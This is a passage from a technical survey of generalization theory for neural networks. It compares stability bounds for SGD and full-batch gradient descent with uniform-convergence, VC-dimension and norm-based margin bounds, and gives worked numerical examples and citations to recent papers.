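$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$$

for any number of steps. This matches the bound for the exact minimizer of a regularized risk, except that $L$ now includes the slope of the penalty, so SGD must keep its parameters in a bounded set. With $\lambda=0.02$ and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is 0.002.

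### Losses with ridges

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so two runs on opposite sides of a ridge move further apart even when they use the same example. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth, a shared step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1+\eta\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and a constant step size of 0.01, the distance can double every 70 steps.

Hardt and colleagues controlled this growth with steps of at most $c/t$. From step $t_0$ to step $T$, the factors $1+\beta c/t$ multiply to about $(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$, a power of $T$ instead of an exponential. That would still be a poor bound if the runs began to separate at step 1, when the steps are largest. But SGD uses one example at a time, and until it reaches the changed one the two runs are identical. The chance that it reaches that example within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. For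 a loss between 0 and 1, the proof allows the maximum difference of 1 in that unlucky case and applies the recursion otherwise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(w_T;z)-f(w'_T;z)|\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2L^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

The proof is free to choose $t_0$, and the best choice gives

$$\gamma\le\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\;T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

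With $L=\beta=c=1$ and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the best $t_0$ is 1,000. Each of the two terms is then 0.02, so the bound is 0.04. But the bound is sensitive to the smoothness constant $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ to 10 increases the exponent from 1/2 to 10/11 and the bound to 3.6, which is vacuous.

In the same recursion, weight decay at rate $\mu$ replaces $\beta$ with $\beta-\mu$, and gradient clipping and dropout reduce the effective $L$.

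The difficulty is the step size. With $c=1$, all 500,000 step sizes sum to 13.7, which a constant step size of 0.01 reaches in 1,370 steps. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, note that approximate convergence with such steps may take an exponential number of iterations. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, likewise finds no useful guarantee on the training error within a reasonable amount of computation. With the constant step sizes that practitioners often use, the recursion grows exponentially. Hardt and colleagues called their own bounds pessimistic because the distances they measured grew more slowly than linearly.

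### The same recursion for full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch GD uses the changed example at every step, but with weight $1/n$. At any given point, the gradients of $R_S$ and $R_{S'}$ differ by at most $2L/n$. The new distance is therefore at most what a step on $R_S$ makes of the old one, plus $2\eta L/n$. In the convex case,

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+\frac{2\eta_tL}{n},$$

which leads to the same bound as for SGD. SGD gets a large push with probability $1/n$, whereas GD gets a push $1/n$ as large every time.

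A GD step takes more computation than an SGD step because it uses all $n$ examples. Ten passes of GD are only ten steps, for which the bound is 0.000004, but ten steps of size 0.01 do very little training. Hardt and colleagues estimate that GD needs about $n^{1.5}$ gradient evaluations to bring the excess risk down to order $1/\sqrt n$, while SGD needs about $n$.

Without convexity the recursion becomes

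$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1+\eta\beta)\,\delta_t+\frac{2\eta L}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\beta n}\Big[(1+\eta\beta)^T-1\Big].$$

With $L=\beta=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $n=50{,}000$, this exceeds 1 after 1,018 steps. Doubling the data postpones that by only 70 steps.

Steps of $1/t$ don't give GD a useful bound either, since the recursion then gives $\gamma\le2T/n$. After 500,000 steps this bound is 20, compared with 0.04 for SGD with the same step sizes. The whole difference arises because SGD usually uses the changed example later. In a shuffled pass, SGD typically first uses it around step 25,000, when the step size has fallen to 0.00004 and the remaining steps can multiply the resulting distance by only 20. GD uses it at step 1, and the later steps can multiply the resulting distance by 250,000.

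| Loss | Steps | SGD bound | GD bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | $\eta=0.01$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strongly convex, $\lambda=0.02$ | $\eta=0.01$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Non-convex | $1/t$ | 0.04 | 20 |
| Non-convex | $\eta=0.01$ | vacuous | vacuous |

All rows use $n=50{,}000$, $T=500{,}000$ and $L=\beta=1$.

A large upper bound does not prove that GD is unstable. Hardt and colleagues sketched how it could be, and Charles and Papailiopoulos gave an explicit example. Their model has one weight and predicts $(wx)^2+wx$, with squared loss. Half of the examples are $x=-1$ with label 1, and the other half are $x=-\tfrac12$ with label 1. The average loss has two minima, separated by a local maximum at $w\approx0.598$. Adding one more example can make the gradient at that point positive or negative. If GD starts there, changing that example sends it to the other minimum, and the loss at some test point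 changes by at least 1/2, however large $n$ is. SGD with a step size of 1 is stable to order $1/n$ on the same data. The two kinds of example have gradients of opposite sign at the starting point, so SGD's first step moves the weight away from it, and the runs on the original and changed data almost always draw the same example for that step.

This construction depends on where GD starts. Changing one of the $n$ training examples can shift the top of the ridge by at most order $1/n$, so a random starting point lands in the sensitive region with a probability of that order. Averaged over random starts, GD with small steps is about as stable here as SGD. The construction rules out a stability guarantee for every starting point, but it doesn't show that GD generalizes worse than SGD in practice.

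Rounding can make full-batch gradient descent (GD) less uniformly stable than SGD, even when the loss is convex. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study updates that a computer rounds to multiples of a fixed spacing $\Delta$. In their example, the full-batch gradient is proportional to the fraction of ones in a dataset of zeros and ones. If that fraction is at a rounding threshold, changing one example changes every GD update by $\Delta$, so the two runs are $\Delta T$ apart after $T$ steps, however large the dataset is. SGD rounds the gradient of one example at a time, and its stability constant stays of order $T/n$ with one parameter and $T^2/n$ with more. Uniform stability gives a vacuous bound for GD in this example because it is defined by the worst dataset. Few random datasets are at the threshold, and for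 two-valued data GD's actual generalization gap is at most of order $T/\sqrt n$.

### Bounds that are the same for real and random labels

These bounds depend only on $n$, $T$, the step sizes, and the constants $L$ and $\beta$, which are worst cases over all possible examples. They don't depend on the labels in the training set, so the random-label objection to uniform stability applies to them in full. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) infer from this objection that practitioners run SGD for long enough that it is no longer unconditionally stable. Training time can't explain why networks generalize with real labels but not random ones either, since random labels don't take much longer to fit.

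One reply is to average over the data distribution. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound the data-dependent stability of SGD over a single pass. For convex losses with steps of $c/\sqrt t$, their bound is of order

$$\sqrt{c\,(R(w_1)-R^\star)}\;\frac{T^{1/4}}{n}+c\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt T}{n},$$

where $w_1$ is the starting point, $R^\star$ is the lowest population risk and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients across examples. A good start and consistent gradients both make SGD more stable. In the non-convex bound, a combination of $\sigma$, the risk at the start and the expected curvature of the loss there can take the place of the worst-case $\beta$.

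This makes the most difference when training starts from a pretrained model, and Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest choosing among candidate starting points by their risk and curvature. It does less to explain the random-label experiment, because a randomly initialized network performs at about chance level on both real and random labels, so its initial risk is about the same in both cases. The non-convex theorem also requires very small steps. With $\beta=1$ and one pass over 50,000 examples, $c$ can be at most 0.0005. If $L=1$, the parameters then move a total distance of at most 0.006.

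Charles and Papailiopoulos start from the end of training instead. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the empirical risk is steep wherever it is above its minimum:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla R_S(w)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(R_S(w)-\min R_S\big).$$

A function can satisfy this without being convex, but it has no bad local minima. If an algorithm ends within $\epsilon$ of a global minimum, removing a training example changes the expected loss at that example by at most

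$$2L\epsilon+\frac{2L^2}{\mu(n-1)}.$$

The result applies to any algorithm that converges, with any step sizes, and implies that SGD and GD are comparably stable. Extending it to uniform stability requires a further assumption about how the minima of neighbouring datasets correspond. Charles and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that this assumption is strict and generally fails when there are infinitely many minima.

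The PL condition holds for some simple networks, including one-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, whose output has a different nonzero slope on each side of zero. But $\mu$ can depend on $n$. For example, when a linear model fits $n$ orthogonal inputs of length 1, its squared loss satisfies the condition with $\mu=1/n$, so the bound stays near $2L^2$ however large $n$ is. More generally, if a network fits every labelling of its training set, $L^2/\mu$ can't stay fixed as $n$ grows, because the network would then generalize on random labels. An explanation based on this bound therefore needs a reason for $\mu$ to be larger on real data.

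### Agreement among gradients

Chatterjee and Zielinski look for the difference between real and random data in the gradients of individual examples. GD moves the parameters along the average gradient. Similar gradients from many examples add up, so replacing one of those examples hardly changes their sum, but a direction that comes from only one example disappears if that example is removed.

They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and a sixth feature shared by all four. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is missing. GD started from zero fits both datasets exactly. On the real dataset, the weight of the shared feature grows four times as fast as the others and ends at 0.8, while the individual weights end at 0.2. If a new example of the same kind replaces one of the four,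 the loss (half the squared error) on the removed example rises from 0 to 0.02. On the random dataset it rises to 0.5, because the remaining examples don't help predict the removed one.

Their measure of agreement, coherence, compares the length of the average gradient with the lengths of the individual gradients $g_z$:

$$\alpha(w)=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_z\,g_z\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\|g_z\|^2}.$$

Coherence is 1 when all the gradients are identical and $1/m$ when the gradients of $m$ examples are orthogonal and equal in length. Multiplying coherence by $m$ gives roughly the number of examples, including that example itself, on which one example's gradient reduces the loss. This number is 2.5 for the toy real dataset and 1 for the random one.

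Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet and on a copy with Gaussian noise in place of the images. In a sample of 50,000 real images, the number peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. On noise, it usually stayed below 5. The contrast was less clear for AlexNet, where the number also reached 40 on noise. In the first convolutional layer, however, the number was about 1 on noise and much higher on real images, and Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that an average over the whole network is too coarse a measure.

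They also prove a bound on the gap, for both SGD and GD, without assuming convexity:

$$|\text{expected gap}|\le\frac{L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\sqrt{2\,(1-\alpha(w_{t-1}))}\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta).$$

The bound is zero if coherence is 1 throughout. The ResNet's coherence peaks at only 0.0008 (40 in 50,000), which reduces the square root in the bound by 0.04% compared with zero coherence. The bound is therefore almost identical for photographs and for noise, and it still grows exponentially, like the earlier recursion. Chatterjee and Zielinski call it extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

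Their stronger evidence comes from changing the algorithm. For each weight, they took the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of the mean, which suppresses directions that few examples support. They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with half of the images replaced by noise. Ordinary SGD fitted everything and had a gap of 77 points. The median version learned the real images but not the noise, and its gap was 26 points. On noise alone it learned nothing. This is good evidence that memorization depends on directions with little support. On the unmodified ImageNet, however, the median reduced the gap only from 47 points to 43, so most of the ordinary gap either has another source or comes from weak directions that the median doesn't remove.

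### Whether better proofs could help

The convex bounds are nearly tight. In *Stability of SGD* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues constructed smooth convex losses and pairs of datasets for which the stability constant is at least $\frac{L}{2n}\sum_t\eta_t$. The examples that differ between the datasets are orthogonal to all the others, so steps on shared examples don't bring the two runs back together. A similar construction for strongly convex losses gives a stability constant of at least $1/(16\lambda n)$. For non-convex losses with a constant step size, they prove a lower bound that grows exponentially with $T$ when the loss is unbounded.

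*Stability of SGD* also states an improved upper bound for non-convex losses. With steps of $a/(\beta t)$ and more than one pass, it would limit the stability constant to $16L^2T^a/n^{1+a}$. A simple counterexample contradicts this. Let the shared examples have loss $-w^2/2$ up to $|w|=\tfrac12$, continued in a straight line beyond, and let the changed example have the same loss minus $w/2$. Here $L=\beta=1$. SGD starts at $w=0$, where the shared loss has zero gradient, and stays there until it uses the changed example. Suppose the steps are $1/t$ and SGD first uses the changed example at step $t$. That step moves the weight to $1/(2t)$, and later steps increase it to about $T/(2t^2)$, or at least past $\tfrac12$, whenever $t$ is below about $\sqrt T$. Such an early use has probability about $\sqrt T/n$ and changes the loss at a shared example by at least 1/8. The stability constant is therefore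 at least about $\sqrt T/(8n)$. With five million examples and ten passes, that is 0.00018, while the claimed limit is 0.00003. Hardt and colleagues obtained the order $\sqrt T/n$ for these steps, so their exponent appears to be right.

A lower bound on uniform stability concerns the worst pair of datasets, and the actual risk might still be low. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, close this gap for smooth convex losses. They construct distributions on which the excess risk of both GD and SGD is of order

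$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta T}{n},$$

which matches the upper bound from stability. The first term is the remaining training error and the second is overfitting, so on these distributions training for too long really does raise the test error.

The upper bound for GD improves to order $1/(\eta T)+1/n+\eta T/n^2$ if a single setting of the parameters minimizes the loss on every possible example. Ignoring constants, with $n=50{,}000$ and $\eta T=5{,}000$, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.0002. Their lower bound matches for $\eta T$ up to order $n$. For longer training, the lower bound they prove has no overfitting term, and they conjecture that none is needed. Random labels violate the condition of a shared minimizer because no model predicts them all, so the condition does separate learnable data from noise, but the theorem still requires a convex loss.

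### Larger steps for homogeneous networks

Several researchers have tried to remove the non-convex theory's requirement that step sizes decay like $1/t$. Lei does so by bounding the gradient of the population risk. For SGD without the PL condition, the bound is of order $n^{-1/6}$. A small gradient means the model is near a stationary point, but the risk there may be high.

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, keep the usual gap and use a symmetry of the network. A network is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^H$. Ordinary ReLU layers without bias terms have this property, and each contributes 1 to $H$. Normalized layers contribute nothing. In a two-class problem, the predicted class is the sign of the output, which depends only on the direction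 $w/\|w\|$. Ma and colleagues therefore measure all losses on the unit sphere, where a step of size $\eta$ acts like a step of size

$$\tilde\eta=\eta\,\|w\|^{H-2}.$$

Their loss is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the output for a wrong one, so training steadily shrinks the weights. If $\|w\|$ falls like $1/\sqrt t$ and $H=3$, steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ in the weights become steps of order $1/t$ on the sphere, where the argument of Hardt and colleagues applies. For general $H>2$, the argument allows steps of order $t^{(H-4)/2}$ in the weights, which is constant for $H=4$. In their experiment with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, training was faster and reached better accuracy with steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ than with steps of order $1/t$.

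The resulting bound for multiple passes is of order $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$, where $m$ depends on the smoothness and range of the loss. By definition, $m$ is at least 4, so the exponent is at least 0.8. For ten passes over 50,000 examples, $T^{0.8}/n$ is already 0.72 before including constants.

The theorem also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never drops below half of the lowest achievable population loss. Ma and colleagues need this assumption about the training loss because they show that if the loss drops further, the gap is at least half of that lowest population loss. An overparameterized network that fits all of its noisy labels violates the assumption.

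## The case for uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound covers any optimizer that stays within the function class, while a stability bound applies to one algorithm with one step-size schedule, so a new optimizer needs its own analysis. Defenders of uniform convergence accept that the class of all functions a large network can compute is far too big to give a useful bound. They argue that the number of parameters is a bad measure of a class's size, and that the functions training finds form a small class under better measures.

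### Counting functions

For one function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2}$. For $N$ functions, the probability that at least one of them has such a gap is at most the sum, $Ne^{-2nt^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class has a gap of at most

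$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

When the 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, the bound is 70 percentage points at 95% confidence, so one perfect score is not surprising. If they each guess 1,000 flips, the bound falls to 7 points, and almost certainly nobody gets more than 58% right.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of $N$, the number of functions in the class, so the class can be very large. A network with $p$ parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most $2^{32p}$ functions. The bound is then about $\sqrt{11p/n}$, which is the old parameter-counting bound with an explicit constant. The constant raises Inception's bound on CIFAR-10 from 5.7 to 19.

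Many of those functions agree on any given set of points, and the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) uses this. It is the largest number of points that a class of two-class classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways but cannot split four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class of VC dimension $v$ can label $n\ge v$ points in at most $(en/v)^v$ of the $2^n$ possible ways. To use the union bound on an infinite class, the proof compares the training set with a second sample of $n$ fresh examples. If a function's training error is far below its population risk, it is usually also far below its error on the second sample, so only the labellings of these $2n$ points count. The resulting bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

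Bounds based on VC dimension are too loose to explain why large networks generalize. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, report that the VC dimension of a fully connected ReLU network is roughly its depth times its number of weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, evaluated the VC dimension $v$ for networks with nine hidden layers, trained on the $n = 60{,}000$ images of MNIST. It ranged from 0.9 billion for the narrowest network to 21 billion for the widest, which makes $\sqrt{v/n}$ between 124 and 596. The measured generalization gaps were about 2 percentage points. A sharper calculation of the VC dimension can't help much, because the known lower bound nearly matches this estimate.

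### Norms and margins in linear models

Rademacher complexity replaces the count of labellings with an average over random signs. The proof again uses the training set and the second sample, this time pairing up their examples. The difference between a function's losses on the two samples is an average of $n$ differences, one for each pair. Swapping the two examples in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's difference but leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the proof can multiply each difference by a random sign. The expected largest gap in the class is then at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses.

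For linear predictors the calculation takes one line. Let the score of an input $x$ be $\langle w,x\rangle$, with $\|w\|\le B$ and inputs no longer than $b$. The supremum over $w$ is attained when $w$ points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S=\frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{Bb}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ in the squared length average to zero. The dimension of $x$ never enters.

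To get from scores to errors, let the labels $y$ be $+1$ and $-1$. The margin of an example is $y\langle w,x\rangle$, which is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. The proof replaces the 0-or-1 loss with a ramp that falls from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin $\theta$. The ramp has slope $1/\theta$, so it multiplies the complexity by at most $1/\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the class then satisfies

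$$\text{error rate}\le\text{share of training margins below }\theta+\frac{2Bb}{\theta\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $B=b=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and every training margin at least 0.1, the error rate is at most 10.8% at 95% confidence. This bound is the same in any number of dimensions, including the infinite-dimensional spaces of kernel methods.

The bound is also worse for random labels. Suppose the 50,000 inputs are orthogonal and have length 1. A linear classifier can then fit any labels, as an overparameterized network can. But with $\|w\|\le1$ its margin is at most $1/\sqrt n\approx0.0045$, which makes the middle term at least 2 and the bound useless. Now suppose every input also has a component along one common direction, positive or negative according to its true label. A linear classifier can still fit any labels, but its margin on the true ones can be far larger, so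 the bound can be useful. A class that can fit any labels can therefore still have a good uniform convergence bound.

Neyshabur and colleagues took the theory of linear classifiers as their model for a theory of networks. Boosting, which builds a classifier by adding a simple rule in each round, was another precedent. Margin bounds explained why its gap between training and test error stays stable even though the class of functions grows with every round.

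### Carrying the idea to deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. Their networks have $K$ weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$. The margin is now the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For ReLU networks, leaving out logarithmic factors and the confidence term, the error rate exceeds the share of training margins below $\theta$ by at most order

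$$\frac{b}{\theta\sqrt n}\;\Big(\prod_{k=1}^K s_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(\frac{a_k}{s_k}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the spectral norm of $W_k$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of the $s_k$ limits how fast the output can change with the input. The quantity $a_k$ measures how far $W_k$ is from a reference matrix $M_k$ chosen before seeing the data. Each unit in the layer contributes the length of the change in its incoming weights, and $a_k$ is the sum of these lengths. With one layer, one output and $M_1=0$, the $s_1$ cancels and the bound reduces to the linear one.

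Dividing by $\theta$ is necessary because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Doubling the last layer doubles every score without changing any prediction. With zero reference matrices, it also doubles the product and does not change $a_K/s_K$, so the ratio to the margin is unchanged.

The proof goes back to finite classes. It replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one from a finite list, which changes that layer's output slightly, and the later layers can magnify the change by at most the product of their spectral norms. The number of networks on the combined list then takes the place of $N$. The product is the weak point:

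| Spectral norm of each layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 3,300 | 640 million |
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million | $10^{15}$ |

Since the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, making up for a factor of 58 takes about 3,300 times as much data.

Earlier bounds were worse because they multiplied Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) across layers. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that if every matrix in a $K$-layer network has rank $r$ and every nonzero singular value equals 1, such a bound requires on the order of $r^K$ examples. For rank 10 and ten layers, that is about ten billion examples, even though the product of spectral norms is 1.

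Neyshabur and colleagues obtained a similar bound with a shorter proof based on PAC-Bayes, a method that bounds the error of randomly perturbed networks. With $h$ units per layer it is of order

$$\frac{b}{\theta\sqrt n}\;K\sqrt h\;\Big(\prod_{k=1}^K s_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{s_k^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Up to logarithms, the final version of the Bartlett bound is never worse than this one, but this formula makes it easier to see when norms beat parameter counting. In the most favourable case, $b\prod_ks_k$ is about as large as $\theta$, and the norm bound beats the VC bound only if $\|W_k\|_F^2/s_k^2$, a soft version of the rank, is below $h/K$. Unstructured random matrices don't meet that condition. For ten layers of 1,000 units with a soft rank of 10, the VC bound at 50,000 examples is about 45 and the norm bound is about 14, so even a favourable network gets a vacuous bound.

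The stronger evidence for the approach is that its complexity measure tends to increase with the generalization gap. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by plain SGD, with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger with random labels and rose along with the gap. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed that growth. Raw margins were much the same for true and random labels, while margins divided by the full complexity measure were clearly smaller for random labels. The measure isn't reliable across tasks, though. Normalized margins on CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, were about as small as those for random labels on CIFAR-10, even though networks can predict test labels far better than chance on CIFAR-100 and can't do so with random labels.

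A lower bound in the same paper shows that the Rademacher complexity grows in proportion to the product of spectral norms if nothing else limits the class. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, reply that such lower bounds reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. They leave open what happens when the spectral norms are near 1 or when the loss is bounded, as an error rate is.

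### Only the functions that training reaches

Most of a trained network's weights owe their size to random initialization. A common scheme gives each weight in a layer of width $h$ a variance of $2/h$, so a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix starts with a Frobenius norm of about 45. This initial size doesn't depend on the training data, so there is no reason to include it in a bound. Setting the reference matrices $M_k$ to the initial weights removes it from the $a_k$. Nagarajan and Kolter recount that the distance from the origin grows like $\sqrt h$ with width, while the distance from initialization stays constant or shrinks. The distance from initialization does grow with the number of training examples.

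The spectral norms in the bound still include the initial weights. Under He initialization, a wide square layer can stretch an input by a factor of up to about 2.8, so the product of the norms over ten layers is about 33,000 before training begins. Typical inputs, however, keep roughly the same length from layer to layer, so much of the bound's looseness comes from directions that the data may never use. Several recent proofs replace part of the product with the size of the activations on the training set.

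Bounding the distance from initialization is one way to prove that training stays inside a small set of functions, to which uniform convergence can then be applied. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the smallest set that any such bound can use, which contains only the functions that a given algorithm outputs on datasets drawn from a given distribution. Their counterexamples address whether even this set can be too large to give a useful bound.

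The strategy needs both a statistical argument and an optimization argument. Bartlett and colleagues gave only the first: they showed that networks with large normalized margins generalize, and left it as an open problem to show that SGD finds such networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) give both arguments for very wide networks in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. They first prove that every iterate of full-batch GD stays near its starting point, then bound the Rademacher complexity of that neighbourhood alone. If the linear approximation of a $K$-layer network at initialization can separate the classes with margin $\theta$, the population risk is of order $K^6/(n\theta^2)$, up to logarithms. This falls as $1/n$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$, and has no exponential dependence on depth. However, for five layers and $\theta=0.1$, the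 theorem requires about $10^{19}$ units per layer, and the bound drops below 1 only after 1.6 million examples, ignoring constants.

### Any algorithm, this sample, every distribution

Once the class is fixed, the guarantee holds for any method of choosing a function from it. Someone can try a hundred settings and keep the best result without correcting for the number of runs. They also don't need to guess the norms beforehand. The proofs divide the possible norms into a grid and apply the union bound over it, which loosens the bound only logarithmically. The resulting bound holds for all weights simultaneously, so a practitioner can evaluate it at the trained weights.

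Unlike on-average stability, uniform convergence also gives a guarantee for the particular training set used. The norms and margins in the bound come from the trained network and its data, and requiring higher confidence increases only the $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ term.

The most theoretical argument is about learnability. A class is learnable if some algorithm's excess risk goes to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution. Uniform convergence is enough for this. If all gaps in the class are at most $\epsilon$ in size, and $\hat w$ minimizes the empirical risk while $w^*$ minimizes the population risk, then

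$$R(\hat w)\le R_S(\hat w)+\epsilon\le R_S(w^*)+\epsilon\le R(w^*)+2\epsilon.$$

In binary classification it is also necessary. Suppose a class can label some set of $2n$ points in every way. Choose one of those labellings at random, and let the distribution draw its examples evenly from the points. A learner with $n$ examples has seen at most half of them and can only guess the rest, so its expected error is at least 25%, although some function in the class makes no errors. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every $n$. So a binary class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, which is exactly when uniform convergence holds for every distribution. No cleverer algorithm, stable or otherwise, can learn a class for which it fails. (For other losses this equivalence breaks down, and some convex problems are learnable without uniform convergence.)

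This theorem doesn't settle the dispute about neural networks. Learnability requires an algorithm to succeed on every distribution, and the proof of necessity uses a distribution with arbitrary labels. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, such a distribution exists at $n=60{,}000$, and every algorithm fails on it. But MNIST is a different distribution, and SGD does well on it. The network's VC dimension is finite, so the theorem also counts it as learnable, but that guarantee is useful only with billions of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter note that results about learnability neither imply nor contradict theirs, which concern one algorithm on one distribution.

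### The best norm-based bounds of 2025 and 2026

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) concludes that norm-based bounds for real networks are generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalization, and often impossible to compute because they contain unknown constants. Recent work has made real progress on how the bounds depend on network depth, but less on reducing their absolute size.

Ledent and colleagues exploit the tendency of trained weight matrices to have approximately low rank. Their bound has a tunable index $p$ for each layer. As $p$ approaches zero, the bound depends on the matrices' ranks, and the number of examples it requires grows with the product of spectral norms only to the power $2p/(p+2)$. For a product of 1,024 and $p=0.1$, that is a factor of 1.9, compared with about a million in the older norm bounds, where the product is squared. Nong and Ledent exploit sparse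 connections in a similar way. They split each matrix into a few large weights, which they count, and many small ones, which they measure by their norm. In the limit, only the nonzero weights matter. For transformers, the networks behind language models, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reduces the dependence on depth from $C^KK^{3/2}$ to $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a per-layer growth factor. With 12 layers and $C=1.5$, this factor drops from about 5,400 to 3.5.

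The table gives the number of examples at which each bound reaches 1 for a ten-layer network with 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Favourable assumption | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | none | 100 million |
| Bartlett and colleagues | all $s_k=1$, soft rank 10, $b=\theta$ | 10 million |
| Ledent and colleagues | rank 10, $p$ near 0 | 1 million |
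| Nong and Ledent | 1% of weights nonzero | 1 million |

Li and Xu go further and give each trained network its own measure, based on how many directions the features in each layer effectively use. They present this as a departure from uniform convergence because the bound varies from function to function, although it still holds for all weights at once, as the Bartlett bound does. On their MNIST networks, the measure fell from 64 million to 48 million as the width grew 64-fold, while the VC dimension rose more than twentyfold and the Bartlett measure stayed above $10^{15}$. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, it fell from 8.8 million at 20 layers to 2.6 million at 110, and the generalization gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points. The measure therefore has the right trend with size, unlike older bounds. But with 50,000 training images, $\sqrt{2.6\text{ million}/50{,}000}$ is still about 7, and a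 gap in error rate cannot exceed 1. The version of the bound that needs only the training sample also depends on a condition on the learned features that Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

A norm-based bound does get below 1 for networks with a single hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure complexity mainly by

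$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^{h}|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|,$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ their starting values and $v_j$ its outgoing weight. A unit contributes only if it has moved and the output uses it. If one unit out of $h$ moves and all outgoing weights are equal, $\kappa$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt h$ than the product of the overall norms in earlier bounds. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that matches their upper bound up to a logarithm. They trained networks of up to 262,144 hidden units to tell ones from sevens in MNIST. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 for more than 200 million parameters and 13,007 examples, and it hardly changed with width. It also stayed below 1 for airplanes against automobiles in CIFAR-10, and none of the older bounds they computed did so in every setting. These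 are easy two-class tasks, however, and training stopped once the training error was below 10% or after a fixed number of epochs. Guessing between two classes already gives an error rate of 50%, so a bound just under 1 guarantees less than a coin flip does.

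## Does uniform convergence fail on the networks that gradient descent finds?

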